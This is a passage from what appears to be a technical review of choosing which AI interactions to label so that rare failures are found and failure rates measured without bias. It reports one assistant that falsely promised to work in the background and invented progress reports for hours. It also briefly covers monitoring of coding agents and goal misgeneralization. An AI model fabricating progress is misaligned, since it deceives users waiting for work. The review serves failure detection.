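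Two sizes of Gemini Nano were trained on an easier and a harder task. The baseline used about 100,000 labels from crowd workers for each task. The new method used about 400 expert labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, not counting those set aside for testing.

| Model | Task | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
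| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The number of training labels fell by a factor of 250 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production.

Better labels may explain much of this result. The crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while the experts' average agreement with each other was 0.81 and 0.78. A model trained on the crowd's labels therefore learned a different standard from the one used to test it. Krause and Chang say that reliably beating crowd labels takes a label quality above 0.8.

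The share of clickbait changed too, from about 5% in the crowd's labels to 40% in the selected ones. Selection probably did help, since at a rate of 5%, 400 random ads would include only about 20 cases of clickbait, compared with 160 in the selected set. But the results don't show how much it helped, because the same experts didn't also label a few hundred random ads.

The smaller model did equally well with far fewer labels, but its kappa was so low that it may have learned little from either set of labels. Because the test ads were also chosen for being easily confused, the scores don't show how much clickbait either model would catch in ordinary traffic.

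### Choosing conversations for review in 2026

AI models can now review whole conversations, so a score no longer has to come from a small classifier. OpenAI uses such a model to monitor its own coding agents. The model reviews each session's actions and reasoning after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). For safety evaluation, OpenAI has also introduced LASER, which combines reasoning models with simple logistic classifiers to find the most valuable data.

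A decline in the user's mood is one signal that is easy to obtain. Sheahan reports that conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one of them, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

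A twofold increase is much smaller than the 10- to 22-fold gains in the 2022 experiment. If the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 18% of the violations. Users may also be happy with a wrong answer or with flattery.

The mood signal is more useful as a first filter for an AI judge. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations. If violations occur in 1 conversation in 1,000, only about 8% of its flags are correct. If the judge reads only conversations where the mood worsened, and 1 in 500 of those contains a violation, about 15% of its flags are correct. In a test set where half the conversations contain violations, 99% of its flags would be correct.

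Sheahan found that newer models are better judges. GPT-5 detected problems more accurately than the older o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. But the test deliberately included a higher proportion of problems than ordinary traffic does, so a judge that performs well on it could still send people mostly false alarms.

One response is to confirm each suspected failure before training on it. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that learns from a customer-service agent's production conversations. A separate, more capable model screens the conversations, and further steps check the suspicious ones. Only confirmed failures can influence training, and the system records the rest as inconclusive or sends them to a person. With a judge like the one in the example, this would keep false failures from making up 92% of a training set, but it could also exclude real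 failures that are hard to confirm, which may be the most useful ones for training.

Users can notice failures that nobody has built a score for. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system in which more than 4,000 automated tests passed during most of the silent failures. The most productive way to find those failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. Users' reports can supply the first few examples that a classifier needs before it can search the rest of the traffic.

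## Does selection notice a model that is confidently wrong?

A query rule can find rare failures only if something sets them apart from ordinary interactions. A model that doesn't know what to do often gives uncertain outputs. But in goal misgeneralization, a model competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, and it may give no sign that anything is wrong.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training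 level, so the rewards could not determine which one the agents learned.

### What the scores would do when the coin moves

Suppose a developer can pay an expert to judge a few moments of play. The most useful moment to label would be when the agent reaches the misplaced coin and keeps running, but a developer using most scores would not select it.

Uncertainty sampling would skip it if the agent gives a high probability to moving right, and so would expected model change. If an agent choosing between two actions is 99% sure of the wrong one, its expected gradient is only a fiftieth as long as the gradient from the correct label.

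An ensemble would probably agree on the mistake. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across training runs with different random starting points, so several such agents would all run to the right. Two rules fit all the training data but disagree about the misplaced coin, which puts it in what Cohn and colleagues call the region of uncertainty. But the ensemble can't reveal that disagreement if none of its members has learned to go to the coin.

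Even the parts of one agent can learn different wrong goals. These agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases, moving away from the place the critic rated highest. A score that compared the actor with the critic would flag their disagreement at the wall but miss that neither had learned that the coin was the goal.

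Novelty detection has the best chance of catching the error, because no training level had a coin in the middle. But the coin takes up only a few pixels, and the agent's internal representation may not encode it.

### Requests for help that come too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested two of these scores on moved-coin levels. Their agent could ask for help at any step, and a second agent trained on such levels would then choose the action. They tried five measures of uncertainty and a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which fits a tight sphere around the training observations and flags anything outside it. They ran each method on 1,000 levels at a range of thresholds.

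All the methods did better than no help, but the uncertainty measures mostly triggered requests for help at the far wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Requesting help at random moments worked significantly better than any uncertainty measure and about as well as the best novelty score, which used the agent's internal representation. That score triggered requests throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between those requests and the coin.

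Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the moved-coin levels themselves to see how much better a rule could do. The rule that took the screen as input triggered help requests 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule that took only the agent's internal representation triggered them 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They suggest that the representation doesn't include the coin at all. That may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agents collected misplaced coins more often than an agent that ignored them would have.

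The results are less discouraging for labelling than for help. Help at the wall comes too late to save the attempt, but a label for the whole attempt would still show that the agent missed the coin. A developer could score each interaction by its most uncertain moment. This works in CoinRun because the agent is in an unfamiliar situation when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end, but an assistant that gives a wrong answer may never face a similar situation.

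Early help from random requests also steered the agent before it made a mistake, which random labels don't do. The experiment is good evidence that these scores miss the coin, but weaker evidence that random labels would train a better agent.

A larger comparison also found no dependable rule. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and random requests at a tuned rate beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple uncertainty measures clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

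The two studies changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the CoinRun result. Danesh and colleagues varied the difficulty of the levels in their CoinRun test, and other tests used larger mazes or blocks of new colours. An agent can become uncertain when a task gets harder, whereas moving the coin left the agent's skills intact and made its goal wrong. A score that does well on difficult interactions may therefore miss a wrong goal.

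In 10 of the 19 environments, a rule trained directly on the test tasks did substantially better than the practical methods. In 15, rules trained this way did better when they used observations of the environment than when they used only the agent's internal state or action probabilities. This supports scoring interactions with a separate model that reads the input instead of relying on the deployed model's confidence.

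### How many varied examples change the goal?

A few of the right labels can be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go to it when it was moved, and randomizing more levels helped further. Agents needed more variety in a maze game, where those trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on its location until it varied over quite a large area in training.

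*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters how often the intended and wrong goals call for different behaviour in training. Suppose they do so in a share $\alpha$ of training cases, and scores run from 0 to 1. An agent with the wrong goal then scores, on average, at most $\alpha$ below the best possible score. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of that best score and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at an agent with the wrong goal.

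Even labelling every live interaction may therefore not be enough. If 1 interaction in 2,000 distinguishes the goals, a model that gets every such interaction wrong loses at most 0.05% of its average score. The developer has to find these interactions and also raise their share of the training data.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by choosing training cases with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable one. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, mazes with misplaced cheese have high regret, so the method keeps choosing them. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in deployment, if deployment contains only kinds of cases that training could have included. In their experiments, practical versions of the method resisted goal misgeneralization better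 than training on a fixed mix, but sometimes still failed.

Regret can't serve as a score for unlabelled traffic, because calculating it requires knowing how well the agent did. It is more useful for deciding how often to train on a known failure.

### A model that trains on its own confident answers

Confident errors do more damage when a model's own answers become its training labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model earns a reward when its final answer matches a verified one. A developer can avoid paying for verified answers by having the model answer each problem several times and treating the most common answer as correct.

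This worked at first, but then performance collapsed. On problems where the majority was wrong, training made the wrong answer more common, so the majority was wrong more often in the next round. When the researchers removed those problems, training stayed stable.

They then asked which wrong majorities were most worth correcting. Training converts the reward for each of a problem's eight answers into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with positive advantages become more likely. If $A$ is the list of advantages under the verified answer and $\tilde A$ the list under the majority answer, the value of a label is

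$$\text{CAG} = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2,$$

which stands for corrective advantage gap. The table works it out for four hypothetical problems.

| The eight answers | Entropy of the answers | CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 7 share a wrong answer, 1 is right | 0.54 bits | 5.66 |
| 5 share a wrong answer, 1 is right, 2 are wrong in other ways | 1.55 bits | 4.88 |
| 7 are right, 1 is wrong | 0.54 bits | 0 |
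| All 8 share a wrong answer | 0 bits | 0 |

Selecting by entropy would pick the second problem, although the first has a larger gap, and wouldn't distinguish the first from the third because their entropy is the same. The gap is largest when the model's answers are nearly unanimous and wrong, which is the kind of error that uncertainty sampling misses. But the gap falls to 0 when all eight answers share the error. This kind of training only compares a model's answers with one another, so the model can't learn from a problem if they are all wrong. A label could still reveal the failure, but the developer would have to correct it in another way, such as by training on a written solution.

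The method can't calculate the gap before it has the label, so it estimates the gap with two small classifiers trained on the labels collected so far. The classifiers use the model's internal states, the lengths of its answers and how those answers are divided. The first selects the 10–25% of problems whose majority answer looks most reliable, and the method uses that answer as the label. The second estimates the gap for the remaining problems. The method obtains verified answers for those with the largest estimates, up to 20% of the total, and drops the others.

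The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model parameters | No verified answers | 20% at random | 20% by entropy | 20% by the new method | All verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

With the largest model, the new method closed 89% of the gap between random selection and full labelling. Choosing by entropy was little better than choosing at random, and neither clearly beat buying no labels.

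Much of the improvement came from discarding bad labels, though. The random and entropy methods trained on majority answers for the other 80% of problems, and both did better when the researchers left those problems out. Selection also helped, since the new method did worse when random choice replaced its second classifier.

The method requests labels only for problems outside the group that the first classifier rates as most reliable. If that classifier is confidently wrong about a majority answer, the error goes into training unchecked.

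### Searching among the confident predictions

Another approach is to look for errors where the model is most confident. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier wrongly judged harmless. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. For comparison, reviewers checked pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores.

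The classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages people submitted for hate speech and more than 25% of those for adult content, compared with 9% and 16% of the sampled pages. It was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors people found. A new model could learn to recognise these errors, so they were not isolated cases. A model trained on the submitted errors was of little use on the sampled ones, and vice versa, so the two methods found different kinds of error.

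The percentages don't show which method took less work, since a person may look through many pages before submitting one. But random review takes a lot of reading. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, reviewers must read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. The main limitation of having people search for mistakes is that they look for ones they can imagine, while live traffic may contain others.

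Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. Their method groups confident predictions by their features and confidence, then labels one from each group. After that it repeatedly labels a case from the group with the highest value of roughly

$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the share of errors found so far in group $i$, $n_i$ is the number of labels spent there and $n$ is the total. After 100 labels, a group with 20 errors in 40 labels scores 0.98 and one with 2 errors in 10 scores 1.16, so the less explored group comes next.

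In one test, a classifier was trained only on black dogs and non-black cats, so it mistook white dogs for cats. The search beat random selection, uncertainty sampling and two measures of distance from the training data. It relies on errors clustering and on the features revealing the clusters. It also had labels for a generous 20% of the confident predictions. A developer with 2,000 labels and 1,000 groups could check only two cases in each group, and would have a 2% chance of finding an error in a group where 1 case in 100 is wrong.

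Once the search finds a fault, it tends to keep returning examples of the same one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, showed that the best policy for this kind of search returned nearly identical photos, mostly of tabby cats near a cage. They instead rewarded each discovery for the number of confident predictions that resembled it but no earlier discovery. By that measure, their method scored 24–46% higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' on four datasets. The comparison favours their method, which was designed for this measure, but the measure suits a developer who wants to find many different faults.

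### Training an ensemble to disagree

An ensemble could detect the misplaced coin if one of its members had learned to go to coins. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains the members to differ. Suppose every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Ordinary ensemble members all tend to learn whichever feature is simpler, perhaps the background. The paper's method trains several heads to fit the labelled photos while making their predictions on unlabelled deployment photos as statistically independent as possible. One head may then learn the animal and another the background. The developer labels the photos on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow on sand, and keeps the most accurate head.

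In tests where the misleading feature matched the label in every training example, this method did better with four labels from the new setting than two standard retraining methods did with 128. It needs unlabelled examples from deployment, which a developer with live traffic already has. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a related success with an agent that kept learning, without reward information, on levels of the game where the coin had been moved, and ended up going to the coin.

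Rare cases are harder. If half the unlabelled photos show an animal on the "wrong" background, a head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background can be accurate and independent. If only 1 photo in 2,000 does, the two heads agree on nearly everything and share about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1. Training can then make them more independent only by making at least one of them wrong about ordinary photos. A developer could reduce the problem by first using a novelty score to gather unusual interactions, then training the heads to disagree on those. That would still require an embedding that represents whatever is unusual about them.

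### Complaints and random labels

Outcomes can reveal an error even when the model is confident. Attenberg and colleagues distinguish errors that reveal themselves, such as card fraud that a customer later reports, from those that usually don't, such as a hateful page that a filter lets through. For self-revealing errors, complaints make a good selection score. Suppose 500 of a million daily interactions are confident errors, and users complain about 5% of them and 0.1% of the correct answers. The developer would receive about 1,025 complaints a day, 25 of them about confident errors. Labelling every complaint would use about half the daily budget of 2,000 labels. The same number of random labels would find only about one confident error every two days.

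The query rule has to receive the outcome, because the model may not respond to it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit targets in the right order by following a partner. It kept following when a new partner chose a bad order, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

Complaints miss mistakes that users can't recognise, such as wrong tax advice that nobody checks. Random sampling can still catch these, because each interaction's chance of being selected doesn't depend on the model, the embedding or the user. But it finds rare failures slowly, and it works only if the labeller can recognise the mistake.

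Random labels alone may also be too few to change the model's goal. If a type of interaction occurs once in 2,000, 10,000 random labels would include only about five examples of it. Matching the 2% that worked in CoinRun would take about 200 examples, and another system might need more. After the first case appears in the random slice, the developer can search for similar interactions, label them and give them extra weight in training.

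## How does selection bias training and measurement, and can it be corrected?

When a developer labels mostly suspicious interactions, its labelled data stop resembling its traffic, a mismatch called selection bias. In the running example, 10% of flagged interactions are failures, compared with 0.15% of all traffic. Selection bias can make training produce the wrong model, and it makes any failure rate calculated directly from the labels far too high. A developer can correct for it by weighting the labels, provided the system recorded each interaction's query probability. Measurement depends on this correction, but it helps training less and can even make a neural network slightly worse.

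### A group of errors that more labels never reach

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which a learner stays wrong however many labels it collects. Adapted to predicting failures, the example goes as follows. Suppose a classifier predicts a failure for every request longer than some limit, and the requests fall into four groups by length.

| Group, shortest first | Share of traffic | Outcome |
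|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | No failures |
| 2 | 5% | All fail |
| 3 | 5% | The shorter half succeed, the longer half fail |
| 4 | 45% | All fail |

The best single limit lies between groups 1 and 2 and gives the wrong result only for the shorter half of group 3, which is 2.5% of traffic.

The learner starts with a few random labels. If it starts with ten, there is a 60% chance that none comes from group 2. In that case, the labeled short requests succeed and the long ones fail, so the learner puts the limit about halfway between them, in group 3. Uncertainty sampling selects requests close to the limit, so every later label also comes from group 3. The learner settles on a limit in the middle of that group and remains wrong about all of group 2, which is 5% of traffic. With a million interactions a day, that is 50,000 errors, all made with high confidence because group 2 lies far from the learner's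 limit.

In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta explains that a learner avoids this trap if it keeps every limit that is still plausible. After the first labels, any limit between groups 1 and 4 fits the data. These limits classify group 2 differently, so the learner requests labels for it. CAL works this way, though it isn't practical for neural networks.

Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to group the unlabelled data by similarity before requesting any labels. Their method arranges the data in a tree of clusters, with one large cluster at the top that splits into smaller ones. It labels random members of a cluster, splits the cluster if the labels are mixed, and then requests fewer labels in clusters where the labels seem to be mostly the same. Because it chooses the members to label at random within each cluster, the method can estimate how many errors it would make by giving the whole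 cluster its most common label.

This method can also waste labels. Suppose half the data are in cluster A, where 5% of cases have the less common label, and half are in cluster B, where the labels are evenly split. The method selects ten times as many cases to label from B as from A. If B's labels are unpredictable, but A could be divided into two parts that each contain only one label, random selection does better.

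### Finding the group is not enough

A random sample of all traffic would include group 2, but the learner might still choose the wrong limit. For example, if the developer buys 1,900 labels at random from group 3 and 100 at random from all traffic, about five labels will come from group 2.

| Limit | Wrong among the 2,000 labels | Wrong in a day's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of group 3 | 5 | 50,000 |
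| Between groups 1 and 2 | About 950 | 25,000 |

Ordinary training counts every label once, so it would choose the first limit, which makes twice as many errors in real traffic.

Inverse-probability weighting fixes the count. Let $\ell_i$ be the classifier's loss on interaction $i$, which is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $p_i$ be the query probability, and let $Q_i$ be 1 if the system requests the label and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated loss over $T$ interactions is

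$$\hat L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{Q_i}{p_i}\,\ell_i.$$

With probability $p_i$, interaction $i$ contributes $\ell_i/p_i$ to the sum, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore

$$p_i \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{p_i} + (1-p_i)\cdot 0 = \ell_i,$$

which is what it would contribute if the developer labelled everything. This holds for every interaction, so the estimate is right on average whatever the query rule, as long as no $p_i$ is zero.

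In the example, an interaction in group 3 has a query probability of about 3.8%, so its label gets a weight of 26. Every other interaction has a probability of 0.01% and a weight of 10,000. The first limit's five errors now count as 50,000, and the second limit's 950 errors count as about 25,000. The weighted totals match the errors in real traffic, so training picks the better limit.

### Learning from weighted labels in a stream

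Beygelzimer and colleagues built a stream-based method around this weight. For each interaction, it does the following:

1. It computes a query probability $p_t$ from the interaction and all the earlier labels.
2. It requests the label with that probability and, if it does, stores the label with a weight of $1/p_t$.
3. It picks the classifier with the smallest weighted loss on the stored labels.

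The method provably finds the best available classifier eventually, even with noisy labels, if every query probability stays above some minimum $p_{\min}$. If a group's query probability is zero, its errors never enter the sum, and weighting cannot correct for the omission.

A very small probability causes a different problem. Given the interaction and its loss, the variance of its contribution is

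$$\ell_i^2\left(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\right).$$

An error with a 10% chance of being labeled adds 9 to the variance of the estimated total, and one with a 0.01% chance adds 9,999. The estimate is right on average, but it is too low on most days and much too high on the few days when the system labels one of these rare errors. Under Beygelzimer and colleagues' bound, the method could need up to $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary training, where $p_{\min}$ is the minimum labeling probability. With a minimum of 10%, that is 200 times as many.

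Their main rule for choosing $p_t$ limits the variance without a fixed minimum. It keeps all the classifiers whose weighted loss is close to the lowest, and sets $p_t$ to the largest difference between the losses of any two of them on the new interaction. If they all have the same loss on it, $p_t$ is zero. Skipping the label is then safe for choosing among these classifiers, because the label would have added the same amount to each one's total loss, but it isn't safe for estimating how often they fail.

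In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, this rule did about as well as a learner with all the labels while requesting fewer than a third of them. A simpler version trained ten decision trees and labelled every case on which they disagreed, plus one in ten of the others. On six datasets it used between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than with all the labels. But both tests compared the method with a learner that labelled everything. A learner with the same number of random labels might have done nearly as well. Ji and colleagues' experiment found something similar, with stopping early saving almost as many labels as selection.

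A minimum labeling probability of 10% is also unaffordable for live traffic because it would require 100,000 labels a day. A minimum of 0.01% would require only 100 labels a day, but some labels would have a weight of 10,000.

### Why weights may not help a neural network

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, tested whether correcting the bias leads to better models. They worked with a pool, in which a case that the learner has already picked can't be picked again, so dividing by the query probability no longer gives the right answer on average. For the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ cases, they derived the weight

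$$v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

where $q_m$ is the chance of picking that case next and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is what that chance would be under random selection. When the two are equal, the weight is 1. With 2,000 labels from a pool of a million, a case that was a tenth as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of about 10.

With linear regression, weighted training gave nearly the best possible model from few labels. With neural networks of about 80,000 parameters that classified small images, the weights again removed the bias from the estimated loss, but the trained models were no better and usually slightly worse.

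Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active selection favours difficult examples, which makes the training loss too high. In their main experiment the two biases were of similar size and partly cancelled, so removing one left the other uncorrected. Linear regression hardly overfits, so it had almost no second bias to offset the first.

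There is also a simpler reason why a flexible model may not need the weights. A query rule chooses interactions by their content, before their labels are known, so requests of a given kind fail at the same rate in the labelled data as in traffic. A model that can fit each kind separately can learn these rates without knowing how common each kind is. The classifier with a single limit couldn't do this, because it had to accept errors in either group 2 or group 3, and only the weights showed which errors were more common.

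This result suggests that developers should compare weighted and unweighted training before adopting weights. It doesn't show that weighting always hurts a reward model, because the study's networks were tiny compared with language models and the harm was small. Mixing random samples into the training data, as Markov and colleagues did at OpenAI, covers all traffic without giving any single label a huge weight.

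### Labels chosen for a model that no longer exists

Labels usually outlast the model that selected them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested the effect of using them to train a different kind of model. They used three types of text classifier and four datasets, including film and customer reviews. Each classifier selected 10% or 20% of a pool by entropy, committee or, for the neural networks, BALD. The researchers then trained every type of classifier on every selection and averaged the results over ten runs.

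Selected labels beat random ones in 60.9% of cases when the same type of model selected the labels and learned from them, but in only 37.5% when a different type learned from them. On film reviews, for example, one neural network reached 67.2% accuracy with random labels, 67.0% with labels it had chosen and 65.1% with labels chosen by a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

Selection worked better for tagging the names of people, places and organisations in text, where it helped fairly consistently, even when labels collected using one type of model were used to train another. Most of the differences on both tasks were small, and changing the networks' initial word representations could alter the outcome.

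These experiments used small networks that predate large language models. A developer that replaces one language model with a similar one may lose less, because both learned much the same things in pretraining. But *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), which surveyed NLP researchers, concludes that the field still hasn't adequately addressed active learning's dependence on such choices.

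Storing the query probabilities helps a later developer correct for selection bias in the old labels. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that when the selection probabilities are known, the bias is known exactly. The developer can then reweight old labels for a new model or, as Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest, use them to estimate how a different query rule would have performed. Neither is possible with labels selected by a fixed threshold, because everything below it had no chance of selection.

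### Measuring the failure rate from selected labels

The bias is more serious when the developer wants to know how well a system works. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* describes an expert who builds a classifier by labeling examples chosen by uncertainty sampling. The classifier is better than one built from the same number of randomly chosen examples. But because the new examples are all difficult, its estimated performance is too low and falls further as the expert labels more of them, which could lead the expert to abandon a project that is going well.

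In the running example, suppose the developer labels 1,000 random flagged interactions and 1,000 random unflagged ones. Each flagged label represents 10 interactions, and each unflagged label represents 990.

| | Labels | Failures found, on average | Weight | Estimated failures in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 1,000 | 0.5 | 990 | 495 |
| Total | 2,000 | 100.5 | | 1,495 |

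The raw failure rate among the labels is about 5%. The weighted estimate averages 0.15%, which is the true rate.

No single day will produce that estimate, because it assumes half a failure among the unflagged labels and the actual count must be a whole number. There is a 61% chance that the unflagged labels include no failures, in which case the estimate is about 0.10%. It rises to about 0.20% with one unflagged failure and 0.30% with two.

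The usual confidence interval is also misleading on days when the 1,000 labeled unflagged interactions include no failures. It is based on the variation in the labels, and identical labels have none. The developer would report a rate of 0.10%, give or take 0.02 percentage points, a range that excludes the true rate. An exact calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% for the failure rate among unflagged interactions. They could therefore contain almost 3,000 failures a day, and the overall rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

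Even with the right weights, this design is only slightly more precise than random selection. Its standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) is 0.071 percentage points, compared with 0.086 for 2,000 labels drawn at random from all traffic.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used weighted sampling in production for over a year to measure the prevalence of content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the share of all views that went to violating posts, so each post counts in proportion to its views.

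Each day the system gives every post $j$ a sampling weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The settings $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both are normally 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every weight above zero. Posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out. The system then fills its quota by weighted reservoir sampling.

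To estimate prevalence, it divides the weighted views of violating posts by the weighted views of all the sampled posts:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}.$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if post $i$ breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the post's share of the total weight. With the normal settings, $p_i$ is almost proportional to views times the risk score $s_i$. The views cancel in $C_i/p_i$, so each post counts roughly in proportion to $1/s_i$. A sample of four hypothetical posts shows the effect.

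| Post | Risk score | Breaks the rules? | Weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Yes | 1.25 |
| B | 0.5 | No | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | No | 10 |
| D | 0.02 | No | 50 |

A quarter of the sample breaks the rules, but the estimated prevalence is 1.25/63.25, or about 2%.

Post D accounts for most of that estimate, so the four labels carry less information than four equally weighted ones. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, $(\sum a_i)^2 / \sum a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the weight in the estimate. It is about 1.5 for these four posts. The 95% confidence interval is $\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{V}$, where

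$$V = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m\,\hat X^2}, \qquad e_i = \frac{C_i\,(Y_i - \hat\theta)}{p_i}.$$

$\hat X$ is the average of $C_i/p_i$ over the $m$ sampled posts, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the sample variance of the $e_i$. The interval widens when a few posts with large weights differ from the rest. Because these posts can distort both the estimate and the interval, the system also resamples the day's data repeatedly to measure how much the result depends on them.

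The system stores how many of each post's views came from each country or part of the site, so Pinterest can use the same labeled sample to calculate the prevalence in any of them.

### When an AI model supplies the labels

A language model labels the sampled posts, following a policy description that Pinterest's experts have reviewed. This costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Before Pinterest launches a new measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three people. Afterwards, people check a random subset of the daily sample, and Pinterest uses experts' reference labels to detect drift in the model's labels.

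Weighting can't remove errors in the labels themselves. If the true prevalence is $\theta$, the model catches a share $r$ of violations and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable posts, the measured prevalence is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, $r = 90\%$ and $f = 0.1\%$, the measurement comes out at 0.19%, nearly twice the truth. For rare violations, a tiny rate of false alarms therefore matters much more than a moderate number of misses. If the developer knows both rates, solving the equation for $\theta$ removes the error:

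$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}.$$

But estimating a very small $f$ requires people to check many acceptable posts. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. When the figure jumps, Pinterest relabels the same posts and sends those that most affect the figure to experts before treating the change as real.

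### How much Pinterest's weights help

In production, sampling by risk scores as well as views raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas. This does not imply an equal gain in precision, as Dobi and colleagues showed by drawing samples of 10,000 from 300,000 simulated posts, 0.5% of which broke the rules.

| Strength of the risk score ($\gamma$) | Violating share of the sample | Width of the confidence interval |
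|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | About 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 made the interval about 46% narrower, which would otherwise take roughly 3.4 times as many labels. Setting it to 4 found ten times as many violations again but gave a worse estimate than ignoring the risk score, because a few low-risk posts with very large weights dominated the result.

The simulation also included a risk score that got worse, as might happen after a change in traffic. The estimate stayed accurate on average, but a severe decline in the score made the interval 63% wider. This is useful in a live system because a failing score increases the uncertainty instead of falsely lowering the estimated failure rate.

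Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per policy area to detect week-to-week changes of 5–6.5%. Few developers could buy that many expert labels, so the method's daily precision depends on AI labelling.

### Choosing test labels by expected loss

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing which test cases to label when evaluating a model. The method picks each case with a probability proportional to the model's expected loss on it, then applies the pool weights from Farquhar and colleagues' paper. If the expected losses were exactly right, a single label would be enough to calculate the average loss over the whole pool, because every case's loss divided by its probability would give the same number.

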